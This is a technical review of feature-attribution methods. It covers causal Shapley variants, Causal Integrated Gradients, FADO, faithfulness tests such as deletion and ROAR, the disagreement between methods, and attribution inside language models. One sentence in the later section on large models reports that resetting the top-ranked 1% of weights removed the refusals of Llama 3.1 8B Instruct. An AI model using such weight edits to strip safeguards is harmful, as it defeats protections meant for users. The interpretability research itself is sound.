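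On real data, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and tracked how well a random forest predicted irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Causal SHAP had the highest average AUROC for both conditions, but it led the runner-up by 0.0005 and 0.0008, while results varied by about 0.02 between runs. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

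### Following the arrows

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of its features. The analyst supplies a graph of the features, with extra arrows from the features to the model's output. An edge intervention fixes the value that one feature sends along one arrow and leaves its other arrows alone. The software intervenes on the arrows one at a time, handling the arrows into a feature before those out of it. It records how much the expected output changes at each step and averages each arrow's changes over all permitted orders. A feature's score is the sum of these averages for its outgoing arrows.

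The toy lender's causal graph has three arrows. Fixing the arrow from income to debt lowers the expected debt from 10 to 5, which adds 15 points. Fixing the arrow from income to the credit score adds 20. Fixing the arrow from debt to the credit score replaces the expected debt of 5 with the actual debt of 20, which subtracts 45 points. Income's attribution is therefore $15 + 20 = +35$, and debt's is $-45$.

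Asymmetric Shapley values give the same scores here because the model is a plain sum. The methods differ when features interact. In the asymmetric version, a cause always comes before its effects, so it gets no credit for its interactions with them. With edge interventions, the cause's direct arrow to the output can come last, so the cause can receive part of that credit.

To test their method, DAG-SHAP, Sun and colleagues replaced any feature that had several outgoing arrows with separate copies, one for each arrow. They computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies and added them up to get the reference scores. The table shows the average distance from these scores when the model was a neural network. Units differ between data sets.

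| Method | Simulated data | Census incomes | Young men's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge interventions | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Causal Shapley | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Marginal Shapley | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional Shapley | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

Edge interventions score best in every column, but splitting a feature into one copy per arrow already assumes that credit belongs to arrows. The test therefore shows that the software computes roughly what Sun and colleagues intend, but it doesn't show that their way of sharing credit is better. For the census and wage data, the reference scores also depend on a graph the researchers assumed.

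Edge interventions take a lot of computation because even a small graph can have many arrows and orders. On a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, explaining one prediction using 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads. Two independent runs differed by about 5%.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, use slopes to make the calculation practical for thousands of features. The analyst supplies a graph, and the software fits a function $s_j$ that predicts each feature from its direct causes. Integrated Gradients credits each feature for its whole movement along the line from the baseline to the input. The causal version splits that movement into the part that the feature's causes predict and a remainder, $h_i = x_i - s_i$. The score is

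$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where the sum covers the features that $i$ directly affects. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

For the toy lender, income rises by 10 along the line, which predicts that debt falls by 5. Debt actually rises by 10, which is 15 more than predicted. Income's direct attribution is $2 \times 10 = 20$, its indirect attribution is $(-3) \times (-5) = 15$, and debt's attribution is $-3 \times 15 = -45$.

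The methods therefore divide the same 10-point shortfall in three ways:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | +20 | −30 |
| Causal Shapley | +27.5 | −37.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, edge interventions, Causal Integrated Gradients | +35 | −45 |

All of the rows satisfy completeness, but only the last one gives income the full effect of earning more.

The formula follows only one arrow beyond each feature. If $x_1$ affects $x_2$, $x_2$ affects $x_3$, and the model reads only $x_3$, then $x_2$ gets indirect credit and $x_1$ gets none. Michiels and colleagues derive an extension for longer chains, but their software follows at most two arrows.

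One experiment tested Causal Integrated Gradients on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features. The reference for each feature was the change in the model's expected output after an intervention on that feature, with the other root features (those with no causes in the graph) held fixed. For the root features, the rankings from Causal Integrated Gradients matched the reference almost perfectly. Rankings from Causal Shapley values matched it nearly as well but took much longer to compute. Both methods used the true rules of the simulation, so the experiment didn't test whether an analyst could learn those rules.

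The next data set was a simulation of gene activity in developing cells. The method was the best of those tested at finding the regulator genes that drove the simulation. It also ranked the right regulators for each stage of development, so its rankings reflected more than which genes were at the top of the graph.

Michiels and colleagues then used real blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. A network predicted exposure from the activity of 6,941 genes, and the graph came from OmniPath, a curated database of gene regulation. Causal Integrated Gradients ranked the regulators that responded to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) did. Its enrichment score, which measures how highly a method ranks these regulators, was two to three times as high. The other two methods were better at finding the genes whose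 own activity changed. No one knows the true graph for these cells, and a method that assigns more attribution to regulators has an advantage in a test that looks for them.

### Effects on the real outcome

Even a correct indirect effect on a prediction may give little information about the outcome. One way to explain the outcome is to use it in place of the model's output in Shapley's formula. Do-Shapley values do this by setting $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. cc-Shapley is similar, but it conditions on the observed value of the feature it is scoring instead of intervening on that feature.

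Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, apply the idea to a short list of possible actions. The name stands for Causal Attribution Score. The analyst specifies a baseline and a target level for each action, and estimates the average outcome for people with profile $x$ under every combination of actions. Shapley's formula divides the joint effect into contributions $\phi_j$, and the score turns them into shares:

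$$\text{CAS}_j(x) = \frac{|\phi_j(x)|}{\sum_k |\phi_k(x)|}.$$

Suppose a training course adds 2 months of employment for one jobseeker, childcare adds 1, and the two together add 4. The training course's contribution is 2.5 months (62.5%) and childcare's is 1.5 months (37.5%). Measuring each action alone would give shares of 67% and 33% and miss the extra month from combining them.

The shares don't show the direction or absolute size of the effects. An action that adds 3 months and one that subtracts 1 month get shares of 75% and 25%, and so do two actions with effects a hundredth as large. Georgiades and Varnava also define a signed version and advise keeping the raw effects when choosing an action.

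In eight simulations with 2,200 people each and three interacting actions, the scores had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for measuring actions one at a time and 0.213 for using population averages. The advantage grew with stronger interactions and disappeared when the actions didn't interact. But the scores were only slightly better at identifying which action matters most, the question people are most likely to ask. They identified that action 80.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% for one-at-a-time effects.

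On two real data sets, Georgiades and Varnava used a variant that explains why an estimated effect differs between people. The first data set covered 9,915 people and the effect of eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan on their savings. Having an individual retirement account ranked second among the predictors of savings but seventh in explaining differences in the effect. The second came from a Pennsylvania experiment with 5,099 unemployed people, some of whom were offered a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked thirteenth among the predictors of the outcome but second in explaining differences in the bonus's effect.

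These shifts show that predicting an outcome and predicting who benefits from an action are different tasks. The new rankings could still be wrong, and the underlying estimates were unstable. Georgiades and Varnava repeated the analysis five times with different random splits of the data. For a typical person in the Pennsylvania data, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration averaged $-0.155$, with a standard deviation of 0.120. The run they used for that person's explanation gave $-0.075$.

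Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate an effect for every column of a table without a graph. After standardising the features, they define a feature's effect as

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. They generated random causal models from 11 families, simulated a table of data from each, and computed the true effects. A transformer with 14.2 million parameters learned to predict the effects from the table alone. It can then process a new table in one pass. The main version takes 3 to 15 features, and a later one takes up to 64.

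The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects on new simulated data with five features. The LiNGAM algorithm infers a graph by assuming linear relations and non-normal noise.

| Simulated data | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Linear, non-normal noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mixed types of variable | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
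| Hidden common causes | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

SHAP doesn't try to estimate these effects, so its low figures are unsurprising. FADO also has an advantage because the test data came from the same families as its training data.

FADO doesn't need a graph because its training data contain assumptions about which causal models are likely. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their network would average the effects over all the causal models that fit the table, weighted by each model's probability. That average can be wrong whichever model is true. In the earlier example, the feature and the outcome are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8. The effect is 1.6 if the feature affects the outcome, and 0 if the outcome affects the feature or something else affects both. If these three possibilities are equally likely, the ideal estimate is about 0.53.

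FADO made larger errors in more realistic tests. Flaxman and colleagues simulated outcomes from real features and added decoy columns that had no effect on the outcome. FADO correctly assigned random noise an effect of almost zero. But it assigned average effects of 0.18 to 0.53 to decoys that were correlated with a true cause, while ordinary regression assigned them less than 0.02. When a decoy was a function of the outcome, FADO assigned it an effect between 0.35 and 1.12, which was still better than regression.

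They also added decoys to data from a real experiment in which a shop randomly chose which customers would get a marketing e-mail. FADO estimated an effect of $+1.03$ for a noisy copy of the outcome (whether the customer visited the website) and $-0.01$ for the e-mail, an underestimate. SHAP also ranked the noisy copy first. Users of either tool still have to remove columns that record consequences of the outcome.

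On 124 real randomised trials without decoys, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate the effect of one known treatment, reached 0.96. Randomised trials are an easy test of causal reasoning because the difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated groups already estimates the effect, so FADO didn't have to separate causation from correlation.

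### When the causal assumptions fail

As in the education example, a wrong arrow can change the answer without the data revealing the error. When Michiels and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into their graphs, removing or reversing arrows made the attributions worse, but adding false ones did almost no harm, presumably because the fitted functions can learn that a false arrow has no effect.

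Methods that restrict the order of features or arrows are more sensitive to false arrows. In the earlier model, which approves applicants with exactly one of two independent attributes, the output for an approved applicant is $\tfrac12$ above average, and causal Shapley values give each attribute $\tfrac14$. If we add an arrow of zero strength from the first attribute to the second, the causal values don't change, but the asymmetric values become 0 and $\tfrac12$. Heskes and colleagues point out this instability. Edge interventions reduce it but don't remove it, giving scores of $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$, because two of the three permitted orders credit the second attribute and one credits the first.

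To draw a complete graph of 20 features, an analyst has to decide for each of 190 pairs whether one feature affects the other and in what direction. Cheng and colleagues look for conditions under which fewer judgements are enough. They change one input of a model, keep the others fixed and average the change in output over the data. They prove that if this average isn't zero, the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that the data include every relevant variable, none of the features is a consequence of the outcome, and the model has learned the true probabilities exactly. They also assume that the data contain no coincidental independence. The analyst then needs only 20 judgements, one for each feature, about whether it is a consequence of the outcome.

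Their theorem also states the converse, that every direct cause has a non-zero average, which is too strong. Suppose a drug raises a man's risk by 0.4 and lowers a woman's by 0.4. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is zero, although the drug affects everyone who takes it.

The requirement for exact probabilities is also hard to meet. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on simulated data to predict the cost of car-insurance claims, and both were 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six largest average changes all belonged to true direct causes. For the random forest, accident severity ranked fourth, though it affects the cost only through other variables.

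Hidden causes make the results worse. In simulations with no hidden variables, agreement between the features that Cheng and colleagues' rule selected and the true direct causes was generally 93% or more. Agreement was between 84% and 99% when they hid some variables but kept a measured cause or effect of every hidden direct cause. When the hidden direct causes had no measured cause or effect, agreement was between 69% and 86%, and the models also became less accurate. In Causal Integrated Gradients, if a hidden factor affects two features, the software counts the factor's influence as part of their direct effects, and fitting the function better can't correct this.

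Some methods need data on combinations of actions that hardly ever occur. The Causal Attribution Score requires an estimate for 8 combinations if there are three yes-or-no actions, and for 1,024 if there are ten. With ten actions, the 5,099 people in the Pennsylvania study would average about five per combination, and comparing people with similar profiles would divide them further. Learning a causal graph also takes data. Ng and colleagues' bowel-syndrome data set had 31 features and only 294 patients for training, which is very little for deciding which of the 465 pairs of features are connected.

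Researchers have proposed many causal attribution methods but tested few of them thoroughly. Sun and colleagues discuss at least eight earlier causal variants of the Shapley value. Heskes and colleagues validated causal Shapley values on only seven features, according to Michiels and colleagues, who know of no study before their own that compared attributions directly with the individual-level effect they used as a reference. Most of the tests with known answers use simulated data, often with the correct graph supplied. The studies also define a correct answer differently. Ng and colleagues compare their scores with SHAP on fewer features, Sun and colleagues with scores from a split graph, and Flaxman and colleagues with effects on the outcome, so errors can't be compared across these studies.

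## How attributions compare with measured effects

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model does. To test this, researchers change the features that an attribution ranks highly and measure how the model responds. The randomisation tests described earlier check only whether an explanation depends on the model's weights, but these tests check whether it ranks the right features highest. They also have flaws, and a method that does well in one test can do badly in another.

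### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces features with a neutral value, such as a grey pixel or a zero, one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and plots the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Suppose two rankings order the same four patches of a photograph. Removing the patches in the first order lowers a classifier's confidence from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while the second order lowers it from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The areas are 0.30 and 0.65, so the first ranking scores better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back, and a large area is a good result.

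Most of these inputs are off-distribution, which can make a deletion test misleading. In the earlier pension example, $w$ is the model's output for the impossible case of a pensioner under 60, and a real pensioner gets an output of 1. Deleting the pension lowers the output by 1, but deleting the age creates the impossible case, and if $w = -3$ the output falls by 4. A deletion test would therefore give a better score to an attribution that ranks age first, although the pension alone determines every real prediction. Grey patches on a photograph can cause the same problem. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain that a drop in performance may come from the missing content or from the strangeness of the image.

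The choice of neutral value also affects the scores, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacements when it compares methods. That paper also optimises the area under the curves directly, so the curves are a poor independent check on the resulting ranking. Some older methods have a similar advantage. Value Zeroing, for example, scores each feature by setting it to zero and recording the change in the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that, in theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing in a deletion test that measures the same change.

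### Retraining without the features

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to try to eliminate the off-distribution problem. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, test images with gaps are no longer outside its training distribution. The original procedure repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, so comparing nine methods at three levels takes 135 training runs.

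But the new network is a different model from the one the attribution explains. In the earlier example of two identical home-ownership columns, suppose the original model reads only the first. A faithful attribution ranks that column highest, but if the researcher removes it, the new network learns the same rule from the second column. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the attribution looks wrong. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy is gone.

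Song and colleagues prove that a ranking can even score better after losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and only the first determines the label. If a model mistakenly relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel. ROAR then removes it and trains a new network, which can still use the first pixel, so the map gets a bad score. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score whatever the model does. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the label, but the model may not use those pixels.

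The shape of the removed area matters too. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Both areas were chosen without using the model. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various attribution methods, which makes the removed areas more like blocks. Across ROAR and a newer variant called ROAD, two kinds of blurring improved the average score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score is weak evidence of a more faithful map. The result doesn't show that blurred maps are worse, since blurring may make a noisy map easier to read.

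### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to deliberately train a model to rely on the wrong feature and see whether the attribution reveals it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network trained on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

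Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder question of whether an explanation would help someone who didn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate children's ages, and they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the signal. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class it had been paired with, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

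They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity in which a perfect match scores 1 and random images score close to 0. The table shows the results for tagged images.

| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
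| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 in their watermark experiments, described earlier. All the methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the signal.

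In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps of a network that relied on a planted signal gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among those who saw only predictions. Warning participants about possible signals did not change the SmoothGrad rating. The only group that clearly rejected the network had received the warning and saw scores for whole concepts, such as "stripes", instead of pixels.

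Adebayo and colleagues also summarise similar tests from 2021. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods were ineffective for signals that people can't easily see. Kim and colleagues found that the methods assigned importance to irrelevant features even in simple reasoning tasks. For text, Bastings and colleagues found that a method's success depends on the task and the kind of shortcut. Tests with planted signals have a known answer, but the signals tend to be unusually strong and localised. A shortcut that a network learns by itself may be more diffuse.

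### When methods disagree

Most users have no planted signal to check attributions against, so they compare several methods and hope for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs, but 24 of the 25 thought score sizes weren't comparable across methods.

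Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features:

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of pairs in the same order, apply to any chosen set of features. One method's top three features might be income (+), debt (−) and job tenure (+), while another's are debt (−), income (+) and age (+). Feature agreement and sign agreement would then both be 2/3, but rank agreement would be zero because no feature has the same rank in both lists.

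"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning: A Practitioner's Perspective" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tables of personal data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple predictions. The data had seven features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 128 combinations of them, and sampling error in its scores can't explain the disagreement. On the news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

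Part of this disagreement is harmless because some methods measure different quantities. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. For example, in the toy lender's model, an applicant with an income of 30, which is 10 below average, has an income slope of $+2$ and an income contribution of $-20$, and both values are correct.

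Users had no good way to resolve these disagreements. In a second study, 25 participants chose between conflicting explanations. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it and gradient times input in 7% of those involving it, often because of a method's reputation or because its explanation matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, comes from 14 people, of whom seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer.

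*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses disagreement between explanation methods by making their agreement part of a model's training objective. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it makes the explanations more faithful only if methods that agree are more likely to be right.

### Agreement and measured effects in GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each layer of the model outputs a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These lists are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts each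 list into a much longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original from it. Ideally, each entry in the longer list represents one concept, such as praise.

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran one-sentence film reviews through GPT-2 Small and used an autoencoder to turn the eighth layer's output at the last token into a vector with 32,768 entries. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these entries whether a review was positive. One probe, a logistic regression, was 76% accurate. The other, a small neural network that used 116 of the entries, was 74% accurate. The entries are the probes' input features, so they are what the attributions score.

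They explained each probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a one-point version of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the slope by the input's distance from the baseline. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula. For the neural probe, they broadly agreed, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.42, 0.62 and 0.80.

To measure effects, the researchers edited one feature at a time inside GPT-2 Small. Ablation sets the feature to zero, and steering adds a fixed amount to it. The autoencoder then rebuilds the layer's output from the edited list, and the rest of the language model runs as usual. The effect is the change in

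$$\Delta = \ell(\text{wonderful}) - \ell(\text{awful}),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a word as the next token. The comparison run also goes through the autoencoder, but with no edit, so that the autoencoder's own errors don't count as an effect.

The table shows two rank correlations across the 116 features when the researchers steered at the last token. "Importance" compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and "direction" also includes their signs.

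| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, one-point version | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | One-point version | 0.20 | −0.03 |

*Statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.*

The attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention. When they repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after the correction. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with 20 features a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even without a correction. For the linear probe, the average importance correlation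 over the ten sets was again 0.26.

The attributions could have been accurate despite the low correlations, because they explained a probe's output, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of next word. The SHAP scores for the linear probe were exact, so replacing a feature with its background average in the probe's input would have lowered the probe's log odds by that feature's score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. GPT-2 may not use these features the way the probes do.

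The near-zero results for direction also have a simpler cause. Each feature's overall score was its average over 2,000 reviews, and for the linear probe that equals

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\text{ reviews}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{ background}}),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and the last term is the feature's average over 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference would be zero in the long run and its sign is a matter of luck. For a feature with a weight of 2 and a true average of 1, a background average of 1.1 gives a score of about $-0.2$ and one of 0.9 gives about $+0.2$. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction moderately well. The three methods also used the same 100 reviews, so shared luck may account for some of their agreement.

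The study also found that scores for single sentences predict the direction of an effect better than averages do. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations with direction for the two probes were 0.14 and 0.09 for single-sentence scores, and $-0.31$ and $-0.44$ for averages. Most of that gap comes from averages whose signs were largely arbitrary.

In a final test, the researchers changed the sentiment of reviews at known places, either by deleting a review's only sentiment word or by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful". GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. The researchers then used the AUROC to measure whether the attributions ranked features that had changed above random others (0.5 is chance).

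| Method | AUROC, insertion | AUROC, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, single sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Average scores | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. But the two edits also differ in length and position. An insertion adds a clause of several words right before the last token, where the researchers read the features, while a deletion removes a single word from anywhere in the sentence.

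All of these results come from one layer of a small, old model, with one autoencoder and one task.

### Attribution in larger language models

Today's language models are thousands of times larger, so the amount of computation an attribution requires is important. A gradient method scores every token or internal component in one backward pass, but the gradient can be misleading. Intervening on each component measures its effect, but requires one run of the model per component. Several methods from 2026 try to match the accuracy of interventions with less computation.

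Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by trial and error. At each training step, their software picks a random number $k$ of components to preserve and gives component $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k),$$

where $s_i$ is its current score, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ makes the weights sum to $k$. Each component's activity becomes a blend of its normal value and its value on a contrasting input, with $\alpha_i$ as the share of the normal value. The software then adjusts the scores so that the model gives its original answer more strongly. One run of training yields a ranking for every $k$. Older methods that train a separate mask for each size cost about 50 times as much.

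On a public benchmark with four language models, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values on the contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A ranking that exactly preserved the original preference at every set size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components often produce a much stronger preference than the whole model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and depends mostly on large sets of components, and they propose an alternative that counts correct answers and gives small sets more weight. Their method also trains on the quantity the benchmark measures, while the gradient methods do not.

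A more practical demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that refuses some requests. When the 1% of weights that the method ranked highest were reset to their values from before fine-tuning, the refusals disappeared and the model kept its abilities. This effect was measured, but resetting other sets of weights might have done the same.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add second derivatives, which measure curvature, because a token can matter even where the slope is zero. Their score multiplies a measure of the attention flowing from a token to the output by a weighted sum of the curvature and the change in the prediction when they mask the token. Each token requires one run of the model for the masking and further backward passes for the curvature. Adding curvature alone does little to correct the errors caused by saturation.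 On the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, an estimate based on the slope and curvature at $x = 1$ is that setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.12, but the actual drop is 0.99.

Each passage in a new set of 2,000 joined an irrelevant story to the facts needed to answer a question, and two GPT models labelled the relevant words. The published formula scales the total credit to 1, then subtracts the credit on the irrelevant part from the credit on the relevant part. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and the next-best method, ReAgent, scored 3.35 to 3.78. HETA never assigns negative credit, so its score under this formula can't exceed 1, and the reported numbers must use some other scale.

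HETA did not keep its lead in a test with images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on models that answer questions about pictures. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, HETA and ReAgent had the two worst results for both insertion and deletion. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers and had come last on HETA's own passages, beat both. VTRACE, the method the paper introduces, had the best results.

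In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present AttriCoT, a method that attributes each step of a model's written reasoning to the steps before it. It removes one step at a time, measures how much less likely each later step becomes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It needs one run per step and no access to the model's internals. On grade-school maths problems, they report gains of up to 15–30% over Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences, and 70–165% over asking a language model to rank the steps. Against the strongest version of each rival, the gains calculated from their table are 3–19% and 41–131%. Doubling the number of runs added less than 1%. The test scored each ranking by removing steps, as AttriCoT does to compute its scores.

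### What interventions leave uncertain

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other, such as the home and the guarantor of the earlier applicant, who needed only one of them. Similarly, if a model writes an intermediate result twice in its reasoning, deleting one copy leaves the other. AttriCoT's more compute-intensive version also removes pairs of steps, but a weighted sum has no term for a joint effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise warn that a feature may still carry the information even when an ablation has no effect. A complete account of $n$ components would require testing all $2^n$ combinations, as exact Shapley values do.

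Interventions can also put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Setting one internal feature to zero leaves on the features that normally accompany it, a combination that later layers never received in training. Swapping in a value from another input has the same weakness, because each value is realistic but the combination may not be. With Arora and colleagues' blends, even a single component's value may match neither input, since it can be 40% from one and 60% from the other.

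The measured effect also depends on the size of the edit. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested different steering strengths, the average change in a probe's predicted probability rose from 0.04 at the weakest setting to 0.30 at one eight times as strong. At that higher strength, 26% of the predictions were close to 0 or 1, where further steering can have little measurable effect. They chose the weakest setting based on a probe that was not the output they later measured. A different strength could have changed the order of the features.

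For the words in a prompt, there are ways to make the missing value more natural. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the words that could have stood in a token's place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one in that context. A token's score is

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with the token unknown})}.$$

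An implausible replacement then has little influence on the score. Computing the lower probability in full requires a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain tens of thousands. The experiments covered eight models but only seven prompts.

Madsen and colleagues instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to fill in randomly masked text. Masked tokens are normal inputs for this model, so deleting a token by masking it no longer takes the model off-distribution. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The approach requires building a new model, so it can't help explain an existing one. Training on masked text also doesn't guarantee that edits to the model's internal activations will produce natural states.
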